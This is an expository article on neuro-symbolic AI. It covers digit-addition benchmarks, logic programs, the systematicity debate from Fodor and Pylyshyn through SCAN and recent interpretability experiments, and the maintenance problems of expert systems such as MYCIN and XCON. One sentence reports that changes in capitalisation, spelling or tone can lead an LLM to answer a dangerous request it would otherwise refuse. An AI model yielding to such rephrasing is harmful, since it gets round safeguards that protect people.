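# Neuro-symbolic AI: the complementary strengths and weaknesses of neural networks and symbolic systems

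## Neural networks, symbolic systems and the aims of combining them

Neuro-symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that combines neural networks with symbolic systems. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using examples. A symbolic system is a program that stores knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and applies them to derive conclusions. Symbolic systems dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, and neural networks have dominated it since about 2012. For most of that time, the two had separate research communities. People want to combine them because each seems to be good at what the other does badly.

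For example, one task gives a program photographs of two handwritten digits, say a 3 and a 5, and requires it to report their sum. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a programming language of the same name, used this task, and researchers in the field still treat it as a standard benchmark. The task has little practical value, but it has only one perception step and one arithmetic step, so it is easy to see which part of a system caused a mistake.

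### Adding digits with a neural network

It is hard to write rules for recognizing a single handwritten digit. A 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the lower right, but some people leave the loop open and others curl the stroke, and each fix to the rule brings new exceptions. The textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* starts from this difficulty in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, then uses a neural network small enough to describe completely for the task.

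The photograph is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 numbers, from 0 for white to 1 for black. In the textbook's example, the middle layer has 15 units. Each unit has its own weight for every input number. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and converts the total $z$ to a number between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the 15 numbers from the middle layer, and the digit with the highest output is the answer. The network has 11,910 weights and 25 biases.

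Many networks turn the ten final scores into probabilities instead. The usual tool is the softmax function, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the longer version of their paper:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for digit $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose the photograph shows a 3, and the scores are 4 for "3", 2 for "8" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Softmax then gives 0.78 to "3", 0.11 to "8" and about 0.014 to each of the rest.

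Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong this output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct digit, which is 0.25 in the example. If the photograph had shown an 8, the same output would have a loss of 2.25. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and the training procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, called gradient descent, then repeats with the next batch of images. Directly maximizing the number of correct answers works poorly because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves that number unchanged, so there is no indication of which way to move the weight.

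The textbook trains its network on MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, and tests it on another 10,000 images written by other people. Its program is 74 lines long, contains no rules about loops or strokes, and classifies over 96 percent of the test images correctly. Refinements raise the figure above 99 percent.

The success of neural networks holds for the training distribution, meaning the kinds of inputs they trained on, at the frequencies in which those inputs occurred. In the early 1990s, machine-learning systems trained on digits neatly written by census workers had error rates below 1 percent on other digits by census workers, but around 10 percent on digits by high school students.

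The simplest neural approach to the whole task predicts the sum directly, without first identifying each digit. In the baseline that Manhaeve and colleagues set up for comparison, a network takes both images at once and chooses among 19 categories, one for each possible sum from 0 to 18. The design does not encode addition or any numerical relation between the categories, so the network must learn from examples that nine different ordered pairs of digits (0 and 8, 1 and 7, and so on) belong to the category "8". If the training data lack a pair, the network may still produce the right sum for it, but the loss does not train it to. Longer numbers make the problem harder, because two two-digit numbers form 10,000 ordered pairs with 199 possible sums, and the network needs a new output layer and a new round of training.

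### Adding digits with a logic program

A logic program, which is a set of facts and if-then rules, does the arithmetic in three lines:

```
digit(a, 3).
digit(b, 5).
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N), digit(Y, M), Z is N + M.
```

The first two lines are the facts that photograph `a` shows a 3 and photograph `b` shows a 5. The third is the rule. The sign `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and capital letters stand for anything that fits. When a user enters the query `addition(a, b, Z)`, the program matches it with the rule, putting `a` in place of `X` and `b` in place of `Y`. It then finds a fact of the form `digit(a, N)` and sets `N` to 3. In the same way, `M` becomes 5. The last condition computes 3 + 5, so `Z` is 8. The list of these steps is a complete justification of the answer.

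The rule covers all 100 pairs of digits, including pairs nobody has tried, and it needed no training examples. Longer numbers need one more rule, which goes through the digits from left to right, multiplies the running total by ten and adds the next digit, so that 3 and 8 become 38. With this rule, the program adds 38 and 25 as exactly as 3 and 5.

The program cannot get from a grid of pixels to `digit(a, 3)`, so someone has to type in the facts in its first two lines. Connecting a symbol to what it stands for, in the world or in data, is the problem of symbol grounding. A purely symbolic solution for handwriting would again need rules about loops and strokes. If someone types `digit(a, 8)` for a photograph of a 3, the program derives the wrong answer, 13, even though every step is valid.

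### Putting the two together

The network can supply the `digit` facts, and the rule can add the digits. A neuro-symbolic system is one in which a neural network and a symbolic component both take part in learning or in producing the answer. Here the network outputs probabilities while the rule above requires definite facts, but Manhaeve and colleagues found a way to connect them that also lets the network learn to recognise digits from pairs labelled only with their sum.

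Combining a neural network with a symbolic system does not remove the network's mistakes. If a network classifies 96 percent of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it reads both digits of a pair correctly about 92 percent of the time, but all eight digits of two four-digit numbers only about 72 percent of the time. The sum is right slightly more often, because two misreadings can cancel. Even with a perfect adder, the system therefore gets many long sums wrong unless the network reads digits almost perfectly.

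Most current work replaces the digit network with a large language model (LLM), a very large neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. An LLM's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes out before it answers. To add 38 and 25, for example, it might write that 8 + 5 is 13, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The network produces these steps the same way it produces any other text, and no outside mechanism checks that one follows from another.

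The symbolic part of a neuro-symbolic system is usually a solver or a proof checker. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formal constraints, or shows that none exist. Given the constraints that two digits add up to 8 and differ by 2, it returns 5 and 3. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that some solvers can handle millions of variables. A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal logic. Solvers and proof checkers accept only formal languages, so a problem in ordinary language must first be translated into one. LLMs now do much of this translation, which is called formalisation.

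Researchers do not fully agree on which of these pairings count as neuro-symbolic. Marra and colleagues include LLMs that work with Lean among their examples. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, requires a system to contain symbolic structures with defined operations that constrain, check or otherwise take part in its training or use. An LLM that looks up documents does not qualify. One that calls a tool qualifies only if it produces something like a query, a program or a proof that a symbolic component then runs or checks. By this test, an LLM that works out 38 + 25 in its chain of thought is a plain neural network, but it becomes part of a neuro-symbolic system if it writes a line of code for an interpreter to run. This distinction affects which approach gets credit when a system does well.

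Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, divides questions between exact programs and a language model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer. Models of that size are unreliable at arithmetic, algebra and formal logic, so Chen's router sends structured questions to the programs and leaves only open-ended word problems to the model. On 100 test questions it reached 98.3 percent accuracy, against 72.0 percent for the best alternative, in which the model writes a program to compute the answer. An agent that had the same exact programs but relied on the model to call them reached only 58.7 percent. Access to symbolic tools was therefore not enough, and a lot depended on choosing reliably when to use them. The test was small and used a weak model, so the result does not show that every network needs such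 help.

### The standard claims about each side

The same contrast appears throughout the field's literature, often in nearly the same words. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, credit symbolic AI with sound reasoning but fault it for brittleness when information is incomplete, and they describe neural methods in nearly opposite terms. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) emphasizes that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) made systems harder to explain and increased their need for data. Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, point out a practical weakness of symbolic programs, which is that the number of possible inferences explodes as facts and rules accumulate.

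The table collects these claims. They are claims and not findings, and the later sections examine them.

| | Neural networks | Symbolic systems | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy or incomplete input | Strong: they generalise from partial, unstructured data | Weak: brittle outside tidy settings | Scaraggi and colleagues; *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* |
| Training data | Weak: they need large amounts | Strong: people write the knowledge in | Manhaeve and colleagues; *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* |
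| Exact reasoning | Weak: often no explicit reasoning | Strong: sound conclusions from the rules | Scaraggi and colleagues |
| New combinations of familiar parts | Weak: no explicit structure for them | Strong: rules apply to any combination | *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* |
| Explanation | Weak: black boxes that experts cannot modify | Strong: readable rules and steps | Manhaeve and colleagues; *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* |
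| Large problems | Strong: learning scales up | Weak: inferences multiply out of control | *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*; Hamilton and colleagues |

Some of these claims predate today's LLMs, which matters most for the entries on reasoning. The two columns may also be less separate than they look. Smolensky (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that symbolic structures can replace the internal representations of several networks, including LLMs, with little change in behaviour.

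### Fast and slow thinking

Researchers often summarize the contrast in the table with terms from psychology. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes human thought as the work of a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Hamilton and colleagues cite several AI researchers who liken neural networks to System 1 and symbolic programs to System 2. *REASON* (2026), a paper on speeding up neuro-symbolic computation, labels the neural part "Fast Thinking" and the symbolic part "Slow Thinking".

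This analogy is not evidence that a machine needs two kinds of program, even if people do have two modes of thought. Kahneman warned at a debate in Montreal in 2020 that people may have taken up the idea of two systems more than they should.

The analogy also fits badly in places. On Chen's Raspberry Pi, the exact programs answered in 1 to 11 milliseconds, and the language model was the slow part. An LLM writing a long chain of thought is slow and sequential even without a symbolic component. Deliberate human reasoning is full of errors, as Hamilton and colleagues note, while a sound logic program makes none beyond those in its facts and rules. The analogy does not favour either camp. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a 2019 debate that step-by-step reasoning is possible within deep learning, and in 2021 gave a talk with "System 2 Deep Learning" in its title.

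### Five aims, and how to test for them

Hamilton and colleagues wanted to know whether neuro-symbolic systems for language deliver what their advocates promise. From earlier surveys they drew five promised benefits: reasoning, learning from less training data, transfer to new domains, interpretability, and out-of-distribution generalisation. Two of those surveys also name recovery from errors and lower energy use, and Marra and colleagues emphasise certification, which means checking outputs against a formal specification each time the system runs. But the five cover most of what people hope for, and each corresponds to a kind of experiment.

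Reasoning is the hardest to pin down. Hamilton and colleagues treat it both as an aim and as the means to the other four, and they find that studies define it in inconsistent ways. For formal reasoning a test is easy to design. The system receives some premises and a candidate conclusion and has to decide whether the conclusion follows, on problems that need one step, then three, then ten. A stricter version also grades the steps, since a system can reach the right verdict by a bad argument. Everyday reasoning has no such answer key. One of their examples is a story in which a dinner table is too wide for the doorway. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, continued it by sawing the door in half and removing the top half. The three-line logic program above would pass any formal test on adding digits and could not even begin on the table. (LLMs have improved enormously since GPT-3, so the story is useful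 as a type of test and is no guide to what they can do in 2026.)

Experimenters test whether a neuro-symbolic system needs less training data than a purely neural one by plotting learning curves. They train both systems on 100 examples, then 1,000, then 10,000, and compare their accuracy at each size. Part of the saving in examples comes from a person's work in supplying the addition rule, which the curves do not measure. Hamilton and colleagues concede that developers can adapt an already trained LLM to a new task with few labelled examples, although the adapted model may fit those examples too closely or lose some of what it had learned before. Outperforming such a model is much harder than outperforming a network trained from scratch.

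Transfer means that a model trained in one domain performs about as well in another. For digit addition, a test could keep the digit reader and replace the addition rule with multiplication, or keep the rule and replace photographs with recordings of spoken digits. The test would compare the model's accuracy in the new domain, after few or no new examples, with that of a system trained there from scratch. A modular system ought to do well, since developers can replace one half and keep the other.

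Interpretability has to be tested with people. Hamilton and colleagues define an interpretable model as one with domain-appropriate constraints that make its reasoning understandable. In the digit task, a person could look at the intermediate symbols, notice that the network classified an 8 as a 3, correct the symbol, and check that the sum changes. Marra and colleagues describe this kind of correction as an advantage of keeping the symbolic part explicit. They also note that the trace shows how the symbols lead to the answer, but not how the network got from the pixels to the symbols. The trace also presupposes that the symbol "3" stands for threes, which correct sums alone do not guarantee.

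Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to give right answers on inputs that differ in kind from the training data. Marra and colleagues mention two tests from earlier work. In one, a model is trained on short digit sequences and tested on longer ones. In the other, it is trained on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few disks and tested with more. In both, the inputs change but the underlying rule stays the same. Whether an explicit rule helps depends on how the inputs change. If the task is to add handwritten numbers, an addition rule should help when the pair 3 and 5 is withheld during training, or when the numbers grow from one digit to four, because the rule does not depend on the training examples. The rule does not help when the handwriting changes from that of census workers to that of high school students, because the difficulty is then in recognising the digits, which the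 network does. A single score that combines these cases would hide the difference.

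## The argument that neural networks cannot combine ideas systematically

The claim that neural networks cope badly with new combinations of familiar parts goes back to the 1980s. Psychologists had begun to model the mind as a neural network, an approach they called connectionism. In 1988, the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn attacked this approach in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They were asking what kind of machine the human mind is, but their argument also matters to engineers. If it is right, a network can combine ideas systematically only by working as a symbolic system.

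### Systematic thought and unsystematic networks

The argument starts from the premise that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can handle one combination of parts can also handle the related combinations. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that it is raining. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals. They expected an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle to be able to learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They also extended the premise to inference. A person who concludes that John went to the store from "John and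 Mary went to the store" also does so when the sentence lists three or four names.

An older argument relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could answer that nobody understands sentences of unlimited length. Systematicity avoids that dispute because it can be observed even in four-word sentences.

The next premise is that symbolic systems are systematic by construction. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a toy machine whose only rule is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") appears on its tape. The rule depends on the form of the expression, so it works on A&B, C&D and expressions with more complicated parts. A&B literally contains the symbol A, and the machine only has to detach it. Similarly, if the addition rule in the previous section can add 3 and 5, it must also be able to add 5 and 3.

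The last premise is that networks are systematic only by accident. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit (or one pattern of activity over many units) stands for the whole of A&B, and a connection from it excites a unit that stands for A. The researcher's label for the first unit contains the letter A, but the unit has no part that means A, and the network would run identically with different labels. A connection from A&B to A does not imply that there is also one from C&D to C. A network could therefore simplify sentences with one, three or five parts and fail on those with two, four or six.

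Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the obvious reply that connectionists could build every network so that it has a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl". They answered that this describes systematicity without explaining it, since something must make real minds systematic, and the only mechanism known to do so was a symbolic one. They agreed that a network can implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits do, but argued that the symbols would then explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so offers no alternative to one.

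Some critics argued that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, and others that specialised networks can be more so, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) recount in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* The argument also has a logical gap. An architecture that permits unsystematic networks need not produce them, because training also affects which network results. Symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could write a logic program that accepts `loves(john, girl)` and rejects `loves(girl, john)`. The guarantee comes from rules stated over variables, and critics and defenders next disputed whether a network can learn such rules.

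### Rules and untrained weights

The psychologist Gary Marcus moved the argument from what networks can represent to what they can learn. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he accepted that the networks then popular in psychology could represent a rule that holds for every item. But he claimed that training could not teach them to extend such a rule beyond the space that the training examples cover.

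*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a later book chapter, gives a simple example. A learner sees the inputs 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with an output identical to it, and then has to supply the output for 1111. People answer 1111, but some networks answer 1110, which also fits the data because the last digit was always 0.

The reason lies in how gradient descent works. Suppose the network has four input units and four output units, and output unit $i$ computes a probability $p_i$ that its digit is 1. With the usual loss, the gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

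$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = (p_i - t_i)\,x_j$$

where $t_i$ is the correct digit and $x_j$ is the input. The fourth input is 0 in every training example, so the gradient for each of its weights is always 0 and those weights keep their random starting values. Meanwhile the fourth output unit sees only the target 0 and learns to stay off. When 1111 arrives, a small random number from the fourth input is usually too weak to switch it on. Learning to copy the first three digits does not help, because each output unit has its own weights.

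Marcus accepted that some networks can follow rules. A network with a single input unit that holds a whole number, and a single weight $w$, computes $f(x) = wx$. If training sets $w$ to 1, the network copies every number, including numbers it has never seen. However, such a network cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers. Whether a network can copy unseen numbers therefore depends on how the designer encodes the input. In Marcus's view, a network that copies every input has implemented a rule, not replaced it.

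Babies seem to learn such rules early. Marcus and his co-workers played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables that followed one pattern, such as ABA ("ga na ga", "li ti li"). They then played new syllables, some in the old pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in a different one ("wo fe fe"). Although all the syllables were new, the infants looked longer at the lights beside the loudspeakers when the pattern was unfamiliar. An experiment on neural networks, described below, uses the same two patterns.

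### Storing a sentence as a sum of products

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network's representation of a sentence has no meaningful parts. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) described a way to build a representation that does. The method treats a sentence as a set of roles (agent, action, patient) and fillers (the words that occupy them), and assigns each role and each filler a list of numbers, called a vector. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, it multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The resulting grid of numbers is the tensor product $f \otimes r$, and the sum of these grids represents the sentence.

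Take "dog chases cat", with short vectors chosen for this example. The fillers are dog = (1, 2), chases = (2, 3) and cat = (3, 1). The roles are agent = (1, 0, 0), action = (0, 1, 0) and patient = (1, 0, 1). Then

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dog}\,\otimes\,\text{agent}}+
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&3&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{chases}\,\otimes\,\text{action}}+
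\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&0&3\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cat}\,\otimes\,\text{patient}}=
\begin{pmatrix}4&2&3\\3&3&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The network stores only the last grid, as the activity of six units. The 4 in the corner is the sum of 1 from "dog" and 3 from "cat", so the sentence looks impossible to recover.

To recover the agent, the network needs an "unbinding" vector $u$ that gives 1 when multiplied with the agent role and 0 with the other two. Here $u$ = (1, 0, −1) works. Multiplying each row of the grid by $u$ gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is (1, 2), the vector for "dog". This always works because

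$$S\,u = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u) = f_{\text{agent}}$$

Smolensky proves that recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A shortcut is to use the agent vector in place of $u$, but this is exact only if the roles do not overlap. In the example, the shortcut returns (4, 3), which is "dog" plus "cat". Smolensky calls this contamination "intrusion".

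The grid for "cat chases dog" has the rows (4, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2), and applying the same $u$ recovers (3, 1), "cat". The two sentences use the same six vectors and the same reading operation, so a network that can store one can store the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised an earlier scheme because it treated "John as agent" and "John as patient" as separate features with nothing in common, a defect that tensor products remove.

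Tensor product representations can become very large, though. Independent role vectors need at least as many units as there are roles, and each level of nesting, where one clause sits inside another, multiplies the total by the length of a role vector. With 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, a simple sentence takes 1,000 units, and one level of nesting takes 10,000.

The larger gap is that Smolensky designed this scheme by analysis instead of having a network learn it. He thought the learning methods of 1990 were probably too weak for a network to find representations of language by itself. The result therefore refutes the claim that a pattern of activity cannot have meaningful parts, but it leaves open whether training ever produces such patterns.

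Fodor still objected on other grounds. Hadley, a researcher at Simon Fraser University, reports that Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that systematicity must follow from a theory of the mind as a matter of law, and that Smolensky's system did not meet this standard. Hadley doubted that any other network of the time would do better if they were right. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) added that Smolensky's vectors encode ordinary symbolic trees, yet the trees are supposed to cause nothing. To Fodor, this seemed to claim the benefits of the trees without giving them any causal role. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that the 1988 argument fails but that its conclusion survives the counterexamples, including Smolensky's. These objections concern what counts as an explanation of the human mind, so they have much less force for someone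 who only wants a machine that behaves systematically. An experiment can settle whether a machine does so.

### SCAN and the effect of practice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known experiment in 2018. It uses SCAN, a set of about 21,000 simple commands, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "walk left" becomes a left turn and a step. A small grammar generates the commands, so the right answer is always clear. Lake and Baroni took recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time, trained them from scratch on part of the set, and tested them on the rest.

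When they divided the commands at random, the best type of network got 99.8 percent of the test commands right. They then withheld every longer command that contained "jump" from training. The networks still saw "jump" on its own, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and all the other combinations. When tested on commands like "jump twice", the same type of network got 0.08 percent right. Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted this sort of gap. In a third division, the test commands required longer action sequences than those in training, and accuracy was around 14 percent.

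When Lake and Baroni withheld the combinations of "turn left" instead, the networks' accuracy was about 90 percent. The action of turning left also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many contexts. "Jump" had appeared only by itself, and nothing in the data showed that it behaves like "walk". A person would assume that it does because of years of experience with verbs, but these networks had been trained only on SCAN.

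According to Griffiths and colleagues, networks with more modern architectures still failed to generalise systematically after training on perfectly systematic data. A different way of training, called meta-learning, did help. Ordinary training fits a network to one set of examples, whereas meta-learning gives it a long series of small learning problems, each with its own study examples and test questions, and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at using the examples to answer the questions. In one form, a single network with fixed weights $\theta$ takes the study examples $D_k$ of problem $k$ as part of its input, and its answer to a question $x$ is $f_\theta(x, D_k)$.

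Lake and Baroni used this form in 2023. Each practice problem had its own small artificial language that gave the words new meanings, so the network could do well only by working out those meanings from the study examples and combining them. The network was a standard transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, in which each position in a text can draw on information from the others.

They compared it with 25 people who learned a made-up language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The people gave the systematic answer about 81 percent of the time, and the network did so at nearly the same rate. The network also made some of the same mistakes, such as translating word by word in order and ignoring the operation. On SCAN's "jump" test, the same approach had an error rate below 1 percent, though it still failed on longer sequences.

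The 2023 result shows that the "jump" failure was not a fixed property of neural networks, because an ordinary architecture overcame it after suitable training. But researchers had to design that training, and a symbolic grammar generated all the small languages used in it, so the network learned to be systematic from data that was systematic throughout. The training procedure, rather than the architecture, supplies something like the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

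### Compositionality, productivity and learning from little

Psychologists have inferred that the mind works by manipulating symbols because people combine known parts in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before, and learn from few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now do all three, so these abilities no longer show that the mind is symbolic.

Examples of combining ideas include an LLM writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, and an image generator drawing a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Some of this evidence is anecdotal, as the paper says. It is also hard to be sure that a combination never occurred in trillions of words of training text, so controlled tests like SCAN remain useful.

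About 67 percent of the sentences that GPT-2 (an LLM from 2019) generates have a grammatical structure that appears nowhere in its training data. LLMs mostly follow the rules of syntax when they produce new structures, but the sentences are less reliably true.

Whether LLMs can learn from few examples depends on whether one counts their training data. A trained LLM can learn a new task from a handful of examples in its input, without any change to its weights. But its training used trillions of words, while a person learns a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million. LLMs trained on that smaller amount have much weaker linguistic abilities.

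Griffiths and colleagues concede other weaknesses. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead an LLM to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. Patterns in the training data can interfere with reasoning. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, which is a failure to bind fillers to roles. People share some of these weaknesses. For instance, both people and LLMs judge an argument's validity partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

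The most important concession by Griffiths and colleagues is that all these networks learned from the products of symbolic systems, including natural language, computer code and mathematics, and that this training was critical to their abilities. They propose using symbolic systems to describe the problem the mind solves, and neural networks to describe the process by which it approximates a solution. This leaves room for Fodor and Pylyshyn's fallback position, that a systematic network is a symbolic system underneath. Griffiths and colleagues say that settling the question will require new kinds of evidence, including evidence about the mechanisms inside networks.

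### How symbol-like mechanisms emerge

In 2025, Yang and colleagues found such a mechanism in existing LLMs. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, turned particular words into abstract variables, while others reasoned over the variables or turned them back into words. In November 2026, Li and Webb asked which conditions produce such mechanisms in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small language models from scratch to control everything the models saw.

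The task uses the two patterns from the infant experiment. A prompt gives one complete example, such as "x y x" for ABA or "x y y" for ABB, followed by the first two items of a new triple, and the model has to supply the third. The items are arbitrary tokens (the units of text a language model reads) and are new in every prompt, so the model must work out the pattern and apply it to other items.

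A correct answer does not show how a model produced it, so Li and Webb also intervened on the model's internal activity. At the third item of the example, where the two patterns diverge, they averaged the activity separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then took a new ABA prompt and, without changing its tokens, subtracted the ABA average from the model's activity and added the ABB average. If the model represents "this is role A" separately from the particular token, this change should make it answer as though the pattern were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which it does.

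| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens confined to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The bottom row describes a bias between tokens and roles. At 100 percent, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A model could then solve the training task by memorizing which tokens were A and which were B, and the flip rate suggests that the models did so. Their accuracy on ordinary test prompts was still near perfect.

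Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that every token that had only ever been an A now appeared as a B. This is a small version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's test, with tokens in place of John and the girl. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and full bias failed it. Models with a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias, although they had never seen the tokens in their new roles either. A likely reason is that remembering each token's role is easy with 100 tokens and hard with thousands, while the rule is equally easy to learn with either vocabulary.

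The flip rate also depended on training time. With small vocabularies, models first reached high accuracy without symbol-like representations, and the flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. A far smaller model skipped this phase and had a flip rate of 96 percent by the time its accuracy levelled off, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

Architecture had little effect on the flip rate, which stayed at 90 percent or above when Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem suited to handling symbols. A plain network without attention reached 100 percent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps. A second task, in which models had to remember which attribute belonged to which name, gave similar results.

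These small models, trained on toy problems, reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found in LLMs. They formed the heads that work out the rule, but they applied it by a different method. The experiment also does not fully answer Marcus, because every token in the reversal test had appeared in training in some role, so the network had adjusted the weights for it. The condition with 200 prompts comes closer to the case Marcus described, because those prompts can contain at most 800 of the vocabulary's 10,000 tokens, and there the models did not generalise. LLMs mostly avoid this situation because they break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that they have met many times.

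### Which version of the argument survives

Neural networks can be systematic without built-in symbolic machinery, contrary to the strongest version of the 1988 argument. The 2023 transformer learned to combine new words correctly, and a network with no special design learned to handle tokens in roles where it had never seen them.

A weaker version of the argument, that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity, holds up. In Li and Webb's experiment, the same architecture on the same task either learned the rule or memorised the tokens, depending on the vocabulary and the bias in the data. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts was high in both cases, so the difference showed only when the roles were reversed or through an intervention inside the network. A logic program with a rule over variables needs no such check, because the rule applies to every item that fits it.

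Fodor and Pylyshyn's fallback claim, that a systematic network must be implementing symbols, is still unresolved, but recent evidence partly favours it. Li and Webb were able to swap one abstract role for another inside a trained network and get the answer that the new role implies, much as if they had replaced a symbol in a program. Smolensky's finding this year that symbolic structures can replace the internal representations of several networks also supports the claim. Neither result shows that everything an LLM does works this way, and Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between a network that simply implements symbols and one that makes them unnecessary.

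## Where hand-written symbolic systems break

A rule stated over variables applies to everything that fits it, but someone has to write it first. The rule must also allow for the case at hand, its symbols must match the world, and the program must find the right chain of rules in a reasonable time. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, researchers tried to build useful programs entirely from hand-written rules and found each of these requirements hard to meet.

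### The labour of writing rules

They called these programs expert systems. An expert system contains hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that record what a specialist knows about a narrow subject, and a general-purpose program that applies them. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by its builders, shows how a user entered a new rule in 1974. The rule was that if an organism came from the blood, stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped, lives without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The user also had to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10, and chose 9.

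To add a rule to MYCIN, a medical expert system, a doctor explained it to a programmer, who entered it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. If something had, the two discussed it. The doctor then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and the cycle started again. MYCIN's builders considered the slowness of this cycle one of the key problems in building an expert system. They had hoped that doctors could write each rule without looking at the others, but some doctors could not decide whether to give a rule a certainty score of 7 or 9 without seeing the scores of similar rules.

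XCON shows that a hand-written symbolic system can need constant work after it is in use. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how the program, first called R1, checked customers' orders for VAX computers, added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it regularly from January 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon* credits it with 80,000 orders by 1986, at 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and savings of about $25 million a year. But Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language and began rewriting the system in it.

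Cyc was an ambitious attempt to write everyday knowledge into a program by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that expert systems failed because they lacked this knowledge. They expected that once a program had enough of it, adding more would become easy, because each new item would resemble something already there. They planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, along with the common sense its writers took for granted. They estimated that the articles would take 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, and could be finished within about a decade.

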